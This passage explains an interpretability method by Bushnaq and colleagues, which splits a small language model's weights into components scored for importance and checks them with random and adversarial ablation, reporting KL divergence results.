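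Filters C and D show the opposite problem, since each looks unimportant when removed on its own. Under the stricter definition, we can't label both unimportant on image 1, a dog, because one possible combination removes both. Labelling D important and C unimportant passes, because D always stays and the network still answers "dog" however much of C we remove. The reverse also passes, as does labelling both important. Bushnaq and colleagues also want as few important components as possible, so their method should keep one copy, and it doesn't matter which.

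Only B is important on image 8, the otter, and no filter is important on images 5 to 7. Over all eight images, the important filters are therefore B and one of the copies, the smallest set that lets the network classify every image correctly. Under this definition, whether the network needs C depends on how we label D.

Nobody can try every combination in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small one, with 67 million parameters, into simple components and trained a second network to give each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The share of the component that remains during a test is

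share kept = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can disappear completely. Besides drawing r at random, they use adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the values of r step by step to change the model's output as much as possible. Random removal can easily miss the worst case. If a layer had 20 copies of a filter and any one was enough, removing each with a probability of one half would remove all 20 only about once in a million tries.

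On average, the method labelled 205 of nearly 10,000 active components as important for a given token. Those labels did not fully meet the definition. After 20 steps of adversarial search, removing components labelled unimportant changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, which is more than the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues require for necessity. The divergence rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320.

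Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 1,000 components play no real part in a prediction, but half of them add 0.01 to a logit and the other half subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, and removing components at random would change the logit only slightly. An adversary could remove just the 500 negative ones and raise the logit by 5. To make this harder, their evaluation applies the same removals to a whole batch of inputs, so the adversary can't exploit noise specific to one input. They leave open how much robustness to require, but suggest basing it on the removals that people would realistically make when studying or editing the model.
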